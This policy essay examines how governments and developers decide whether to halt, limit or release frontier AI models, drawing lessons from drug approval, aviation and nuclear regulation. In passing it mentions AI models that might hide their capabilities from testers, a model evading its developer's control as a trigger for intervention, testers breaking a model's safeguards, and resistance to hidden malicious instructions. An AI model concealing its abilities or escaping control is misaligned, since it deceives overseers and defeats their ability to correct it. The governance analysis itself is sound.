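The United Kingdom has one of the strongest testing bodies, UK AISI, but no frontier AI law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. UK AISI therefore relies on developers to let it test their models. When its staff broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, they had no legal power to make OpenAI fix the weakness or delay the model. Developers are probably more willing to give access to a body that cannot block a release, but they can also ignore findings they dislike.

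Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. If a company breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, officials can order it to suspend the service.

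China sets the strictest test for public release of the four governments, and the company has to show that its service passes. Under the technical standard published in 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Chinese regulators can therefore keep a service from the public without proving that it would hurt anyone. But the standard mainly measures whether a chatbot produces forbidden content, which reveals little about whether an AI agent could attack a power grid. The rules also exempt research and internal use.

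### Two proposals from Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic backed two quite different powers to stop a model. The first is in a confidential draft bill that it was circulating among members of Congress. Politico obtained the text, and Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

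Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill that would let the government step in only against a foreseeable, imminent harm that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess each developer periodically and report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use by itself.

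The thresholds of $1 billion or 50 casualties come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft lets the government step in only when harm on that scale is imminent. The hypothetical model from the rule for waiting had a 2% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, ten times the draft's threshold, and the rule favoured a six-week check. But a judge would hardly call a 2% chance imminent, so under the draft the government could not insist on the check.

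Going to a judge has advantages, because the government would have to produce its evidence and the developer could answer it. Neither happened properly in June. The draft would have ruled out the order against Fable 5, so Anthropic had a clear interest in it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the draft represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June.

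In his November essay, published about six weeks after the draft came to light, Amodei asks for much more. His proposal, which he calls "an early outline", would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

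Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he points out that the October draft, the only federal bill the company has promoted, did not try to do what the essay describes. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though he says he would love to be wrong. Amodei has promised to make the legislation one of his top priorities. It should be fairly easy to see which of them is right once Congress has a bill with the power to block internal use.

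### What is before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the broadest support among lawmakers, focuses on transparency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft (LessWrong, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The Act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Under the longer draft, auditors with full access to a company's records and staff would have checked its compliance every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). That draft would also have barred states for three years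 from regulating how companies build AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful on balance because it would override the states.

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, another bipartisan group proposed a "kill switch", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. "Capable" is a low threshold because, read literally, it ignores safeguards. The department could have used that reading to shut down Astra, which OpenAI had declared Critical for cybersecurity by September, however well protected the model was.

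The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the June order's voluntary review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do these reviews.

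If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay and give officials a good reason to finish on time. However, an understaffed agency would let models through unchecked, and a developer could use up the review period by answering questions slowly. Congress could prevent such stalling by pausing the review period whenever the agency was waiting for information from the developer.

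Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to take the decision away from both companies and agencies. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until the country has comprehensive rules, Common Dreams reports. Developers who ignore it would face 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot. The ban would remove the need to judge each model, but someone would still have to decide when a system surpassed human abilities, and tests of that are already disputed. Amodei objects to any general stop because he considers it infeasible and believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

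According to Common Dreams, Amodei's proposals are more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped to combine his package into a single bill for a vote in December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

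### Who has to prove what

The proposals differ most on the burden of proof, which decided the argument on the night before the Challenger launch.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | The government must show a judge that grave harm is imminent | The model stays available |
| "Kill switch" bill | Homeland Security must find that the system is capable of catastrophic harm | The department decides |
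| American AI Security Act | The NSA must finish its review in 30 to 60 days; the developer must then carry out its recommendations | The NSA can ask for more safeguards, but only before its deadline |
| Amodei's outline | Above a set level of ability, apparently the developer must show that safety has kept pace | The government can hold the model |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Nobody; no evidence about one model would lift the pause | Development stays paused |

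There is a good case for making the developer prove that a model is safe, because it has the model, the test records and the staff who understand them. This also forces the developer to look for dangers, whereas it gains by not looking too hard if the government has to prove them. In *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can trigger enforcement. The rules on which models need review should therefore not depend on what companies volunteer.

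But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so an official who required such proof would never approve one. In the essay that Common Dreams quotes, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further and argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Reviewing models one at a time, they say, would therefore let companies carry on "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, requiring the government to prove danger would stop almost no releases, and requiring developers to prove safety would either stop every release or become a formality. Their argument is strongest for models that might hide what they can do. It is weaker for bypassed safeguards and many cyber abilities, which testers can measure, though imperfectly.

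The burden of proof can shift during a dispute, as it already does in American courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on limited evidence, and in an emergency without hearing the other side, but such an order normally expires within 14 days. To keep the restriction, the party that requested it must then make a fuller case at a hearing. Under a similar rule for AI, officials could have shut off Fable 5 on the Friday night based on Amazon's report, but would have had to prove their case to a judge by 26 June or let the model return.

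Before the government could suspend a model that the public is already using, the Atlantic Council would require it to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send that finding to the responsible committees of Congress within 48 hours. A written finding would have forced officials to explain themselves in June. Requiring the harm to be ongoing seems too strict, though, because it would make the government wait for the first successful attack even when it had good evidence that one was coming.

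## Limited release, conditional approval and faster deployment

Officials and Anthropic spent June arguing over whether Fable 5 should be available at all, but decision-makers who are unsure about a model can also limit its release. A developer can open the model to selected users first, block some functions, cap usage, or release it with a date for reviewing the decision. It can also give earlier access to people who would use the model to protect others.

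### Steps between yes and no

Selecting users reduces the number of people who could misuse a model. The developer can check who they are and cut them off if they break the rules, although this doesn't help if someone steals a trusted user's password. Blocking the most dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber functions, lets the developer admit more people, but the developer then depends on its filters to keep those functions blocked.

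A usage cap limits how much harm a fault can do while testers are still looking for it. If a developer's tests cannot rule out about 21 incidents a day at a million daily tasks, capping use at 50,000 tasks a day would reduce that number to about one, which its staff could investigate. A cap does little to prevent harm that takes only one successful request, such as help with a biological weapon.

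A review date turns a release into a conditional approval by fixing the day on which the further evidence is due.

These steps can be worth taking when a full hold is not. In the invented example used earlier for the rule for waiting, a check that found only 30% of dangers prevented 60 of expected harm and cost 79.6, so the developer did better to release the model at once. Suppose that during the six weeks of checking, the developer gives the model to selected users who receive a share *g* of its weekly benefit. If the model is dangerous, they let through a share *e* of the harm. Limited release then beats immediate general release when

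*p·s·H* > (1 − *g*)·*c·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f·F* + *p·e·H*

If *g* is a half and *e* is 2%, the right side is 30 + 19.6 + 4 = 53.6, which is less than 60, so the developer should start with the selected users. If those users received only a tenth of the benefit, the right side would be 77.6 and the limited release would not be worth it. The developer therefore has to choose users it trusts who also need the model.

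### Three limited releases

| Model | Who chose the first users | How many | Time until wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | 63 days, from 7 April to the launch of Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI proposed names and the US government responded | About 20 organisations | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | More than 650 organisations | Two weeks, from 30 September |

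Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners for Mythos Preview besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic disclosed how it had chosen the second group. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members, an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

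Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The limited release also showed how reliable the model's judgement was. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated serious in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

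Everyone outside the programme had to defend themselves with weaker models. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the strongest cyber tools, but by June it had chosen only about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand that would need them. The decision to end the restriction was also hard to follow. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in between, but it had not set a test for them in either of its posts about the programme.

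Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked this of an American AI company. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access at first.

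It is unclear who chose these organisations. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). After CAISI had tested the model, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). If a customer had challenged its exclusion, OpenAI and the government could each have said the other was responsible. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan complained that companies faced a licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal.

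OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to learn whether the safeguards held and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Twenty trusted organisations could help with the second aim, but they were unlikely to attack the safeguards as criminals would. OpenAI partly made up for this by continuing to pay experts to attack the safeguards during the preview. The small number of organisations also made it easier to miss problems that affect few customers. If a problem would affect one customer in a hundred, the chance that at least one of 20 would run into it is about 18%, compared with over 99% for 650 customers.

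OpenAI complained that the restriction kept its best tools from developers, businesses and defenders. Thirteen days is a short wait, but the preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. By OpenAI's account, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. OpenAI reported stronger cyber capabilities in all three models, so officials had some reason to be careful. Still, they could have asked OpenAI to hold back only Sol, the strongest, and release the other two. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release of all three to 9 July.

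Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to members of its Fairwind Program, which gives cyber defenders early access to its models. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record, and members may give access only to their own security teams. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, so organisations that use a competitor's cloud may find it harder to join. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that members and Google's internal teams get a version without the cyber guardrails. A limited release can therefore be more dangerous per user than a general one, which makes vetting more important.

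Google said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Two weeks later it opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not to free users. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google was by then advertising results such as a rise of more than 35% in code submitted by its internal AI agents, which don't show whether the safeguards had improved. The cheapest subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Charging for access may deter some misuse, but a company would also do it if it only wanted to make money.

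### When early access reduces risk

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier frontier models had missed it, according to BOL News. If Google had kept the model from defenders for another six months, the flaw might have gone unfixed until an attacker found it. Developers therefore need to justify withholding a model from people who could use it this way, just as they need to justify releasing it.

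Early access reduces risk if defenders can confirm each flaw, write a patch and get people to install it before attackers have a comparable tool. Otherwise, it mainly produces a list of unfixed flaws that someone might steal.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, defenders seem to have had enough time but too few people. Serious flaws that Mythos found took two weeks to patch on average, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But by 22 May the maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827. More patches were bound to follow, because the industry usually allows 90 days before making a flaw public, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

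Suppose a model finds 300 flaws a week and maintainers can patch only 100. After ten weeks, 2,000 flaws will be unpatched, and giving the model to more people who only look for flaws will make the backlog worse. Organisations that can repair their own code don't have this problem. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were faster because they were fixing their own software.

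Early access should therefore go first to organisations that own important code and have staff to repair it. Volunteers will need help with repairs as well as access to a model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can also use the credits to write patches, but the backlog suggests that more of the money should have gone to the people doing the repairs. Google pairs its model for defenders with a tool that writes and checks patches. Flynn (2026) claims in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the tool cuts weeks of work to minutes, though users still have to install the patches.

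### The Pentagon's 30 days

In January 2026 the Pentagon directed that its AI suppliers be able to deliver new models quickly. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the department must arrange deliveries in a way that "enables" deployment of the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and must treat this as a primary criterion in future purchases. A slow supplier may lose a contract, but the clause does not require commanders to start using a model within that time. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, describes the directive more broadly, as a requirement to deploy the models within 30 days.

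There is a good case for the policy. If the Pentagon took a year to approve a model, its staff would be using one several generations old. Older models are also not always safer. Google says Argon resists hidden malicious instructions in documents and web pages better than any of the company's earlier models. If so, staff would be easier to attack while they waited for it.

However, the same directive treats testing, certification and security authorisation as possible "blockers". A board meets monthly to remove them and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, said that it now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of these barriers are surely pointless paperwork, but others help officials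 find out whether the model works. Officials must also report each month how fast they are deploying AI, which will make it easier to justify skipping a test than running one unless they count failures just as carefully.

Suppliers may also find it harder to block functions. Defense One (2026) reports that the department wants "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts within 180 days, so a supplier presumably could not insist on withholding a function that the law allows.

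A month leaves time for a short outside test, but the first month after a model's release is risky. Fable 5 was offline for 18 of its first 30 days. The Pentagon could still move quickly and avoid much of this risk by requiring a decision within 30 days instead of readiness to deploy. Officials could approve the model for every task, approve it only for low-risk ones such as summarising public documents, or refuse it with reasons.

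### Emergency approval of medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a medicine only if there is substantial evidence that it works. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product on weaker evidence, but only if it reasonably believes that the product may be effective, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that patients have no adequate approved alternative. It can revise or revoke the authorisation at any time.

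For the first Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA decided in advance how much evidence it wanted. In October 2020 it told manufacturers to provide at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the people in their trials. The White House had resisted this rule, which made authorisation before the November election unlikely. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November. In their trial of about 44,000 people, 8 people in the vaccine group had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the equally large placebo group. Outside advisers debated the data in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The FDA had completed its review in 21 days without waiving the main safety requirement.

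The agency had used the same power much less carefully in March, when it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. The evidence came from laboratory work and small, weak studies. In early June a large British trial showed no sign of benefit, with 25.7% of patients given the drug dying within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Meanwhile, surging demand had made it harder for people with lupus to get a drug they depended on.

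The FDA could correct its mistake because researchers elsewhere were running a proper trial. A developer that releases a model on weak evidence can't count on someone else to find out whether the decision was right, so it should arrange a study before the release.

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine shows how to pause a product already in use. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause after six women developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, a rate of less than one case per million doses. The agencies told doctors how to recognise and treat the clots. By 23 April they knew of 15 cases, mostly in women under 50. They then lifted the pause and added a warning.

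The clots affected about one vaccine recipient in 500,000, a risk too small for any trial of ordinary size to find. The company had tested the vaccine in about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Limited releases of AI models will miss rare dangers for the same reason, so a developer still needs monitoring and a plan for pausing after general release. The vaccine pause did less harm than it might have because Americans could get two other vaccines. A developer can similarly reduce the harm from a pause by keeping an older model available.

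### Makena

The FDA's other fast route is accelerated approval, which it created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. The agency approves a drug based on an early sign, such as a laboratory measurement, that it will probably help patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena this way, to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. A trial of 463 women had found fewer early births among those who took it. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in March 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo, and the babies of women on the drug were no healthier.

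Makena nevertheless stayed on the market for another four years. FDA advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency's drug centre took another year to propose withdrawal, the company contested the proposal, and the hearing was not held until October 2022. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. The company could keep selling the drug during the dispute, so it gained financially from the delay.

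Early approval had also weakened the later evidence. American women who could get the drug from their doctors had little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo, so the researchers recruited mostly abroad. The company then argued that the result might not apply to Americans. For the same reason, an AI developer that wants a control group should set one up during the limited release, while many eligible people are still waiting for access.

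In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it simpler to withdraw such approvals.

### Approvals just before a deadline

A firm deadline can cause problems of its own. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has aimed to finish its reviews by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

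| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high. For example, if 2% of the other drugs later left the market for safety reasons, about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline would have done so. The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

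FDA staff disputed the study in a letter to the journal the same year. They said it had misclassified some drugs, and they found no statistically significant link when they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published another study that linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

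Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so harm attributed to the deadline could come from the drugs themselves. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and these would presumably include many of the hardest cases. The evidence is too uncertain to show how much harm deadlines do, but it does suggest that an agency should check whether its approvals cluster near its deadlines, which requires only a list of dates.

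### Review dates that bind

Makena's approval had no end date, and the FDA's review deadlines may have rushed its staff into saying yes. A review date for an AI model should avoid both faults. The most important choice is what happens if the date passes without a decision.

During a limited release, the best default is probably to let existing users keep the model and add no new ones. That stops the number of people exposed from growing, and it avoids the sudden loss of access that Fable 5's users experienced. The developer wants more customers, so it has reason to deliver the evidence on time. The reviewers have less reason to hurry, so they should have to publicly explain any extension. They would also face less pressure than a drug reviewer who must either approve or reject, because they could widen access a little, keep it the same or narrow it.

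If a model is already in general release and its developer has not produced the evidence it promised, the permission should revert to the last limited stage. Freezing access at its current level would achieve almost nothing. Reverting works only if the developer has not published the weights.

The evidence needed should determine how long a limited release lasts. A developer that wants to be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 uses needs about 300,000 uses without an incident, assuming its monitoring would catch one. If 20 customers each make 1,000 requests a day, that takes 15 days. With five customers it takes 60 days, so a smaller release carries less risk each day but may have to last longer.

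*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review their AI controls on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, and write down in advance which events would lead to tighter restrictions or suspension. Xavier has not tested the idea in practice. The cycle may suit a ministry's own use of AI, but OpenAI's two Astra releases were only 75 days apart, so a quarterly review of the first would have come after the second was on sale.

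None of the three limited releases of 2026 began with a binding date. OpenAI expected to release GPT-5.6 more widely "in the coming weeks", Anthropic planned to release a model like Mythos "in the near future", and Google gave no date for Argon, as Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted at the time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI and the government could have announced on 26 June that CAISI would report by 10 July on whether the safeguards held, and that the 20 organisations would keep their access if the report was late. GPT-5.6 might well have reached the public on the same day as it did, but customers without access would have known what they were waiting for and how long it would take.

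## Keeping the decision-maker independent and answerable

A review date helps only if the reviewers want to get the decision right. A body with good evidence and full power to stop a model can still decide badly if it depends on the firms it checks, also promotes their products, or takes the blame for only one kind of error.

Suppose testing is over and the body must either release a model or hold it back. With *p*, *H* and *F* as in the rule for waiting, holding is better when *p·H* > (1 − *p*)·*F*, which means when *p* is above

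*F* / (*F* + *H*)

In the earlier example, *H* is 10,000 and *F* is 200, so the cutoff is about 2%. A biased body gives one of these losses the wrong weight, which moves the cutoff. The weights in the table are invented.

| Body | How it weighs the losses | Holds a model if the chance of danger is above | Error it makes too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Counts both in full | 2% | Neither |
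| Depends on the firms it checks | Counts a tenth of the harm | 17% | Missed dangers |
| Promotes what it regulates | Counts the loss from a false alarm five times over | 9% | Missed dangers |
| Takes the blame only for disasters | Counts a tenth of the loss from a false alarm | 0.2% | False alarms |

An unbiased body would hold back the model at a 5% chance of danger and release it at 1%. A body that depended on the developer would release it even at 5%, and one that feared only disasters would hold it back even at 1%.

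Fear of blame can keep officials from taking precautions. A supervisor who closes a troubled bank may be blamed for the losses that follow, while one who waits can hope that the bank recovers. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Fear of blame may have been only part of the reason.

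### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliners, but it delegates some of the work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America reported. Boeing paid employees known as authorised representatives to check designs on the FAA's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

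The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote in 2020, describes how Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot, based on a single sensor. In 2013 a representative agreed not to present MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that presenting it as one would raise costs and lead to more certification and training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives told the FAA about the test pilot's delay.

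In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would go unaddressed.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, relying on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

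The FAA said in its defence that it had followed the evidence. On 12 March it saw no basis for grounding the MAX, and the next day it grounded the aircraft after new satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. But two crashes so close together were already strong evidence. Airlines at the time had roughly one major accident for every five million jet flights, and the MAX had made fewer than a million. If it had been as safe as other jets, the chance of two or more accidents by then would have been below 2%. Regulators abroad apparently had no better information than the FAA, but they were less willing to let the aircraft fly while they waited for more.

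The FAA let the MAX return on 18 November 2020, after about 20 months on the ground. Boeing and many commentators had expected a quick software fix, but reviewers found further safety problems during the grounding, so most of that time was not a false alarm. According to Good Morning America, the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, maintained that the certification system was not broken but accepted that it could improve. The committee replied that an aircraft could comply with every rule and still crash twice in five months.

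On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9, a larger version of the MAX, over Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and flights resumed two days later. It also stopped Boeing from increasing production. The FAA had probably learned from 2019, but this decision was easier. The hole was visible, mechanics could inspect an aircraft within hours, and the order affected far fewer aircraft. A quick grounding is also weak evidence about the earlier oversight, which had failed to catch the missing bolts.

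An evaluator can depend on a company for information as well as money. The FAA relied on Boeing to explain how the aircraft worked, even though it did not depend on Boeing's fees for its funding. AI evaluators rely on developers for information in the same way, whoever pays them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. In 1971, small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core the way designers expected. At public hearings that began the next year, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules. Meanwhile, the commission had been moving money from safety research on existing reactors to a new type it wanted to develop.

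The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development work to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

Critics later accused the NRC of the opposite mistake. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. The order says the NRC guarded against remote risks without giving enough weight to the downsides of that caution.

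Delay may also lead to deaths. In *Electricity generation and health* (The Lancet, 2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, hundreds of times the figure for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. If it would have replaced coal plants like those, each year of delay leads to about 200 deaths. The regulator isn't blamed for these deaths because nobody can identify the victims.

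But regulation was only one reason for the decline. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 then frightened the public. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 but did not begin commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, mainly because of construction problems that a faster regulator would not have prevented.

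The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The 2025 order went further, calling for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and setting a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners without giving a reason.

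It is sensible to tell a regulator biased towards false alarms to count the losses from delay, but judging it by how many reactors companies build would give it the industry's goal, which the old commission shared. CAISI already has a mixed mission. When the Commerce Department announced it in June 2025, its tasks included testing models for danger and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That did not make the department lenient towards Fable 5, so a mixed mission may matter less than politics in a particular case.

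### Who should set the pace

A developer that judges its own models is also regulating a product it promotes. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in his November essay. He believes that leading the field helps Anthropic move other companies towards safer practices but also speeds the field up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but does not want AI executives to set the pace. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without the government backing that bank supervisors have. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who work beside its staff with the same skills for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them, while those who get matching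 salaries will be taking money from Anthropic's investors.

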